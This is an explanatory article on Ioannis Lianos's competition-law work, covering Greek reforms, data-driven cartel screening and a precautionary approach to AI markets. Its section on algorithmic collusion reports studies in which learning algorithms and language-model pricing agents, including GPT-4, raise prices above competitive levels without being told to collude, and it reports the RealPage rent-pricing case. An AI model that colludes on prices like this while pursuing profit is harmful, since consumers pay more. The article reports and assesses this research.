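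This account comes from the provision's main advocate, and companies could have had respectable reasons to object. The same conduct might have fallen under Article 2, Article 2A and eventually the DMA, with a different test for each. A Greek firm would also have faced a rule that its competitors in most other EU countries did not. Lianos acknowledged that it had been hard to win support for the idea even before businesses opposed it. He first had to convince the other members of the committee, and then a government that wanted to know why an academic concept mattered to the Greek economy. During the public consultation, businesses sent comments, but civil society groups, whose support he needed, sent few.

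### What Law 4886/2022 changed

Parliament passed the rest of the reform in early 2022, about a year after the deadline for implementing the ECN+ directive. The government's bill was still titled "modernisation of competition law for the digital age", although it no longer contained its most original digital provision.

Article 1A, added at the start of the act, covers invitations to collude and announcements of future prices between competitors. Suppose the owner of a bakery chain tells a trade meeting that she will raise prices by 8% next month and hopes others will do the same, and nobody replies. Under the ordinary cartel rules, an authority has to show that the firms reached some understanding. Article 1A allows it to act against the invitation itself. This power is useful in a country with many concentrated markets, but it belongs to traditional cartel law and has little to do with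 ecosystems.

The law the Hellenic Parliament published also revised the rules on notifying, reviewing and suspending mergers, and on the HCC's composition and procedures.

### Searching for cartels with data

Lianos had more success with tools that did not require adding new concepts to the law. In January 2021 the HCC published *Computational Competition Law and Economics* (Lianos, 2021), a study of how competition authorities can use computing. HCC staff and outside experts wrote it with a team from the BRICS Competition Centre. Most of the tools it describes are designed to detect bid-rigging in public contracts. Russia's tool, called "Big Digital Cat", had detected eighty cartels. The HCC wanted to monitor ordinary prices as well.

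The commission therefore built a data platform that collects prices every day from the main supermarkets, petrol stations and the Athens fruit and vegetable market. Officials can use it to compare firms and products over time and spot unusual changes. By the end of 2023 it was checking 60,000 product codes a day. A separate website lets people report violations anonymously. Lianos thought this especially useful in Greece, where leniency (lighter penalties for cartel members who confess) had never worked well because people in a small market all know each other.

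The study also proposed a statistical screen for cartels and for prices that are excessive or meant to drive out rivals. Its first step compares a product's price growth with that of a similar product or group of products, the counterfactual:

*excess growth = (log P<sub>t</sub> − log P<sub>t−1</sub>) − (log C<sub>t</sub> − log C<sub>t−1</sub>)*

Here P is the product's price, C is the counterfactual's price, and t is the period. The period should be at least a month because firms may raise prices gradually to avoid notice. If a brand of pasta goes from €1.00 to €1.10 while similar foods go from €1.00 to €1.02, its excess growth is about 0.095 − 0.020 = 0.075, or 7.5%. The screen flags the product if that growth is far outside the usual range.

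A firm's closest competitor is a good counterfactual if the firm is acting alone, but a poor one if the two are in a cartel, because their prices will rise together. For cartels, the study suggests using the product whose price is the fifth or sixth most closely correlated, since cartels rarely have more than five members.

In the second step, economists estimate how the price normally depends on costs and demand, and test whether that relationship changed at the time of the flag. If flour had become more expensive, the pasta maker would probably be cleared at this stage. If nothing in the data explains the change, officials have a reason to investigate but no proof of an offence, because a firm may lawfully decide on its own to charge more.

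The screen has a serious weakness because it looks for changes, so it will miss a cartel that kept prices high throughout the period. The economists tested it on simulated data, in which they knew which firms were colluding, rather than on past infringements. It did well, but real prices are noisier.

### How much suspicion is enough?

False alarms are a legal problem as well as a technical one. The study describes tests at significance levels of 1% and 0.1%. If an authority ran such a test once on each of 60,000 products and every firm was innocent, it could expect about 600 false alarms at the 1% level and 60 at the 0.1% level.

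To prevent "fishing expeditions", EU courts require the European Commission to have reasonable grounds to suspect a particular kind of infringement before its inspectors enter a company's offices. They have ruled against the Commission in several cases where its evidence was too weak. Lianos and his contributors welcome this protection for the rights of defence, but fear it could discourage authorities from monitoring markets with data unless it is adjusted.

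They raise a similar concern about proof. Judges are used to evidence about particular events, such as an email in which two managers agree a price. A statistical model uses a general pattern to infer what probably happened in one case. The study calls for courts to be more open to such evidence, and cites a 2016 English ruling that let a party use software to sort documents by relevance. The ruling gives limited support, because a lawyer can check the software's selections by reading the documents, but nobody can check an inferred cartel so directly.

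In his farewell address, Lianos called on-the-spot checks essential and digital tools helpful, and in practice he did not treat the screen as a substitute for inspections. The HCC had set up a forensic IT unit in October 2020, but it had not finished automating its checks when he left.

### Sustainability and international roles

His work on sustainability came closest to polycentric competition law in practice. Rival firms may want to cooperate on a green project, such as dropping a type of packaging, but worry that the authority will treat their agreement as a cartel. The HCC published a discussion paper on the subject in September 2020. The HCC and the Dutch authority then commissioned a technical report from environmental economists and competition economists on how to measure environmental benefits in competition cases.

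In July 2021 the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) proposed a "sandbox", in which companies could bring it a project early and learn how to design it lawfully. Lianos had small firms in mind, because they struggle to finance green investment and legal uncertainty makes investors more reluctant to fund them. His draft of the competition bill also provided for letters in which the HCC would promise not to act against a project that served an important public interest.

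A company gets an answer before it spends its money, which removes some of the unpredictability that critics of polycentric law complain about. But officials weigh the benefits against higher prices in talks with the companies, and consumers may have nobody there to represent them. Lianos told Ramundo that competition law could make only a very marginal contribution to preventing climate change.

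In December 2020, members of the OECD's Competition Committee elected Lianos to its bureau for 2021, and they re-elected him for 2022. The Hellenic Competition Commission later announced his selection for the High-Level Group on the DMA, which advises the European Commission on how to apply the law. He had told Ramundo that the DMA would be a very useful tool, but that EU countries should remain free to experiment with their own competition rules.

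## AI markets and the case for precaution

The Greek price screen could compare this month's prices with last month's, but in AI markets competition authorities may not know which harms to look for or how likely they are. In *Synthetic futures and competition law* (2025), Lianos argues that authorities may still act before anyone has proved harm. He relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious threat is not by itself a reason to do nothing.

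Lianos focuses on harm to competition. He sets aside AI's effects on democracy, the environment and labour's share of the economy, as well as existential threats, although he thinks these may call for precaution too.

Lianos takes four features of new technologies from writing about a "coming wave" that includes AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology. Asymmetry means a few firms may gain power that states would struggle to contain. Hyper-evolution is the speed at which the technologies spread, which favours firms that are already large. Omni-use means one technology serves many industries, so strength in one market can help a firm in another. Autonomy means systems act without a person deciding each step, which makes their effects hard to predict. Electricity also spread to every industry, so the case for treating AI differently depends largely on speed and autonomy.

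### When an authority has no probabilities

Authorities normally weigh costs and benefits using estimated probabilities, which Lianos calls ordinary risk management. Suppose that blocking an AI partnership would deprive society of benefits worth 50, and that allowing it might create a monopoly that does 1,000 in harm. If the probability of the monopoly is *p*, the expected harm is 1,000*p*, so blocking is better when *p* is above 5%. But if experts' estimates of *p* run from 1% to 30%, the expected harm could be anything from 10 to 300, and the calculation does not show whether to block. An official could use the midpoint, but would need some reason to trust it more than the other estimates.

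Lianos distinguishes between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as an insurer does with records of thousands of house fires. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities, as with the partnership. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. He thinks ordinary risk management works well only for risk, and that authorities often face uncertainty or ignorance in AI markets.

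He adds that some harms are irreversible. Suppose the authority could break up the monopoly later at a total cost of 100. Blocking the partnership now would be worthwhile only if the probability of a monopoly were above 50%, so the authority should wait even if the highest estimate, 30%, is right. If nobody could undo the monopoly, the threshold would stay at 5%. Lianos fears that AI markets are closer to the second case, because feedback loops can tip a market suddenly towards one firm. He explains why this might happen but gives no way to measure how close a market is to tipping.

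The precautionary principle has a weak version, in which uncertainty is normally no excuse for inaction, and a strong one, in which regulators must act once a threat passes some minimum level. Lianos mostly favors something close to the weak version. He wants measures that are proportionate to the threat and introduced in steps so that authorities can learn from each one, and he would accept more false alarms to miss fewer real harms.

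He also believes the principle describes what authorities already do, and cites their many reports on AI. This is weak evidence, because an authority committed to ordinary risk management would also want to study a new market.

### Can pricing algorithms collude?

Lianos sorts the possible harms into three groups, using the economist Alan Randall's classification. Algorithmic collusion is a new threat that authorities can foresee and prevent. Exploitation of users may not look harmful until the technology is widespread. Concentration across the AI stack (the chips, cloud computing, data, models and applications needed to supply AI) builds up gradually through business as usual, which makes it hard to undo.

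Researchers have the most evidence on collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple programs set prices in a simulated market, usually with two sellers. Each program kept a score, *Q*, for every price it could charge in every situation, and updated it after each round:

*new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q(s′)]*

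Here *s* is the situation (the sellers' recent prices), *a* is the price chosen, *s′* is the situation that follows, *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on future profit. If a price has a score of 100, earns 12 and leads to a situation whose best score is 100, then with *α* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.95 its new score is 90 + 0.1 × (12 + 95) = 100.7. The programs also sometimes tried random prices.

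The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had instructed them to collude, and they could not communicate. The effect weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, and few shops could afford to experiment for that long.

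Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as faster reactions to rivals' prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict that station's adoption.

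Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), estimate in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that margins rose by roughly 15% on average. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. These results suggest weaker competition, because a local monopolist should also have gained if the software merely predicted demand better. But the economists could not tell whether rival stations used the same software, and a shared supplier would be a different problem from programs that learn to collude.

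Language models do not need a long training period for each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw all the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, as well as its own notes from earlier rounds. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices still rose above the competitive level, and rose further when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they included a reminder that lower prices sell more. When the researchers added a sentence about avoiding price wars to an agent's notes, the agent charged more. They later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

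Lianos saw early experiments of this kind as a more serious warning than the older simulations. Newer ones suggest that the outcome depends on how many agents compete and how they differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two patient agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. Three patient agents reached 36%, but five reached only 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely reduced the increase, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

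Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, a market where most standard algorithms end up near the competitive price. Language-model agents that read the full price history and set a price every round kept prices high when competing with each other. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only periodically chose a range of prices and the probability of charging each, moved towards competitive prices. An auditor would therefore have to examine how a company uses a model, as well as the model and its instructions.

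Pricing software can also help buyers. Fisher (2025) reports the arguments that it lets rents fall faster in a downturn and that better forecasts may tempt cartel members to cheat when they expect high demand. As evidence accumulates on both sides, collusion looks more like an ordinary risk, at least in markets as well documented as German petrol, and the case for a special principle weakens there.

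### RealPage and the American bills

Lianos's most prominent legal example is RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants accused it of using landlords' confidential data to push up rents, and the US Department of Justice and eight states sued it in August 2024.

RealPage and the Department of Justice settled in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the deal stops RealPage from using competitors' sensitive information to set rents. ProPublica, the news organisation that investigated the software in 2022, reported that RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases, and that a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, Fortune (2025) reported.

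The settlement needs a judge's approval. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reports that the government was still defending it in court around 1 May 2026. WSOC-TV, a North Carolina station, has reported that a judge approved it, but the report is undated and may describe the November filing. Some landlords have settled too. Courthouse News reported that a judge approved the federal settlement with Greystar, and MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) covers LivCor's $7 million settlement with nine states.

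Lianos also cites two bills from 2024 as examples of stronger precaution. One would have banned landlords from hiring a company to coordinate rents, without requiring proof of harm in each case. The other would have restricted pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data and given enforcers an audit tool. Both bills lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

The RealPage case only partly supports his argument. Prosecutors could use existing antitrust law because competitors sharing confidential data is a familiar problem. But three years passed between ProPublica's investigation and the settlement, which fits his complaint that authorities act late.

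The case also bears on an objection from the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, who in 2020 called algorithmic collusion "fundamentally unimportant" for competition law because there was little evidence of it and few cases. Lianos answers with newer research, which is a strong reply to the point about evidence. But RealPage is not a case of programs learning to collude by themselves. As Clark and Ershov point out, a firm that adopts such a program on its own would not break the law in most countries. So the shortage of cases may be due as much to a gap in the law as to the absence of a problem.

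### Exploitation and the AI stack

AI may let sellers work out how much each customer would pay. Suppose a product costs 5 to supply, and three buyers would pay up to 20, 14 and 8. If the seller must set a single price, the most profitable is 14, which earns a profit of 18 from two sales. The first buyer pays 6 less than their limit, and the third goes without. With personalised prices, the seller can charge 20, 14 and 8 and make a profit of 27. All three buyers now get the product, but each pays their limit, so none is better off for buying it. Lianos accepts that the overall effect is ambiguous. He also worries about large-scale manipulation, which he thinks authorities' reports have overlooked.

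Lianos's concerns about the AI stack begin with chips, where Nvidia is dominant, and cloud computing, where most developers depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google. High fees for moving data out can make it expensive to switch providers. Developers may also run out of free public data, and models can deteriorate if trained repeatedly on other models' output, so companies with their own supply of real data have an advantage. A cloud company that invests in a model developer could keep the model from competitors or favour it in its own products.

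Lianos acknowledges that most of these theories of harm (accounts of how conduct would damage competition) are conventional, and that authorities have done little to adapt them to AI. He also repeats the UK competition authority's point that a trained model's performance is essentially fixed, so extra users do not immediately improve it. That weakens the comparison with social networks, although a large firm can use feedback to improve its next model.

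The evidence since then is mixed. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) reports that firms adopting non-generative AI did not gain significantly more market power, but that concentration in AI innovation is correlated with concentration in sales. This may be because successful firms do more AI research.

### From bans to case-by-case review

Lianos matches the response to what an authority knows.

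| What the authority knows | Response |
|---|---|
| It has no advance evidence about harmful outcomes, and containing them would be impossible or very costly | Strong measures, possibly a ban |
| It knows the possible outcomes but not their likelihood, and can tell which types of case are more dangerous | A reversed burden of proof for those types, with remedies in steps |
| It has evidence of both the outcomes and their likelihood | Case-by-case review, perhaps with a higher standard of evidence |

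If the burden of proof were reversed, a cloud company that wanted exclusive rights to a leading model would have to show that the deal was harmless. This is a moderate proposal, since competition law already uses presumptions. Bans are harder to defend, because Lianos accepts elsewhere that precaution requires credible evidence of a threat, and an authority can hardly have that if it knows nothing about the outcomes. His example of a law with bans, the EU's AI Act, does not address competition risks.

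Lianos argues that competition law has been precautionary before. The US Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the Supreme Court later explained that Congress was concerned with "probabilities, not certainties". Under this "incipiency doctrine", authorities in the 1960s blocked mergers that would have raised concentration only moderately. The doctrine declined from the late 1970s, as Chicago School economists persuaded enforcers to focus on price and output. He sees part of it returning in recent US merger guidelines, which cover a dominant firm's purchase of a young company that might become a serious rival.

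Two other doctrines also consider what might happen in the future. Courts recognise that a firm outside a market can keep prices down if firms already in it fear it will enter, and EU law can condemn conduct for its potential effects, provided they are not purely hypothetical. Some economists also argue that a merger can harm innovation even if the rival's unfinished product would probably have failed. For example, if a product has a 10% chance of success and would save buyers 500, shelving it costs them 50 on average.

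But that last calculation is ordinary risk management, as is much of a doctrine about "probabilities". These precedents show that the law allows action against likely harm. Lianos has to show more, because his principle is meant for cases in which nobody can say how likely the harm is.

His early-warning tools are easier to accept. They include horizon scanning, in which officials search systematically for emerging threats, as the UK authority has done with AI. Authorities could also use expert forecasts and simulations of many interacting agents. Companies could "red team" their own systems by deliberately looking for ways the systems could harm competition, and independent experts might later do the same in government audits. Sandboxes, like the one he proposed in Greece, would let authorities observe a new business model on a small scale. He wants people affected by a technology to take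 part alongside the experts.

Such tools could turn some uncertainty into risk. In the partnership example, research that narrowed the estimate from 1–30% to 10–20% would settle the question in favour of blocking.

### Objections to precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle would require action on speculative evidence, even at high cost, and would end in paralysis. For example, blocking the partnership might keep a useful medical tool off the market, so the principle could count against both blocking and allowing it. Lianos replies that authorities should compare the risks on each side and treat lost benefits as a harm. This avoids paralysis, but authorities must again do much of the weighing he found inadequate, often without knowing the probabilities. The principle then amounts to a preference for intervention when the harm would be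 hard to reverse, and he does not say how strong that preference should be.

Aurelien Portuese, another critic, wants an "innovation principle" to balance precaution, because precaution can deprive society of useful inventions and make the law less certain. Lianos accepts a weak version of this but objects to treating precaution and innovation as opposites, since an authority can be precautionary about innovation itself by keeping several lines of research open. He also cares about the direction of innovation, including whether it supports sustainable development. This is a good answer to the claim that precaution must reduce innovation, but it offers no guidance on what an authority should do when a partnership would fund one line of research and discourage another.

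More recent critics emphasise the benefits of such partnerships. PYMNTS's *Navigating Strategic Partnerships In the Age of AI* (2026) calls them essential to innovation, risk-sharing and market entry because developing AI takes so much capital. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Chipping In*, a guide for Canadian policy, finds little evidence that competition at the frontier is less than intense, but still supports action by the competition authority if infrastructure firms could shut out new competitors. Lianos concedes that partnerships with chip makers may have ambiguous effects, but he does not work out how to weigh the benefits or what evidence should be enough to allow a deal.

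Others warn against copying platform rules to AI. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* rejects mechanically repeating the approach to Big Tech, and ICLE adds that advance rules written without AI in mind may soon become outdated. Lianos's preference for adjusting remedies in steps partly answers this. In *What happens when digital competition policy meets AI?*, Pryor fears that misguided competition policy could undermine the safe development of frontier AI. Lianos does not seem to have answered this concern, and the 2025 article does not address it because it leaves safety threats aside.

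### Scaling laws and interoperability

In *‘Scaling Laws’ and Interoperability as the Backbone of the Digital Economy* (December 2025), Economides, Lianos and Makridis consider when the law should impose one particular remedy, interoperability, which requires one company's product to work with another's. In AI, scaling laws describe how models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. The three authors treat these laws as signs of supermodularity, the same kind of complementarity that Lianos finds in digital ecosystems.

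For example, suppose a model scores 10 with little data and little computing power, 12 with more of just one, and 16 with more of both. Extra computing power adds 2 points for a developer with little data, but 4 for one with plenty. The developer with more data has more reason to buy chips, and its lead may grow. If a rule gave its rival access to the data, the rival would also gain 4 points from extra computing power. But the first developer might then spend less on collecting data, and sharing could expose users' private information.

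Economides and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks. They want interoperability to weaken the links that entrench a firm's power and preserve those that support quality, safety and innovation. This is more specific than a general call for precaution, although in the example the link between data and computing power both entrenches the firm's power and supports those benefits.

Lianos seems to have done most of his 2026 work on AI in discussions of this kind. His UCL centre co-organised a workshop in New York on 24 March, and NYU Stern's *Interoperability as a Design Principle of the Digital Economy* (2026) lists him as moderator of the sessions on scaling laws and on AI, blockchain and the metaverse.

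The European Commission had already begun to apply the remedy to AI. On 27 January 2026 it opened proceedings under the DMA to specify how Google must make Android interoperable for AI and share search data with third parties. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published by the European think-tank network EPICENTER, criticises this as regulating AI "into insecurity". Economides and colleagues also list security among the possible drawbacks of interoperability, so the two sides differ mainly over whether the security risks are a reason to leave Google in control.
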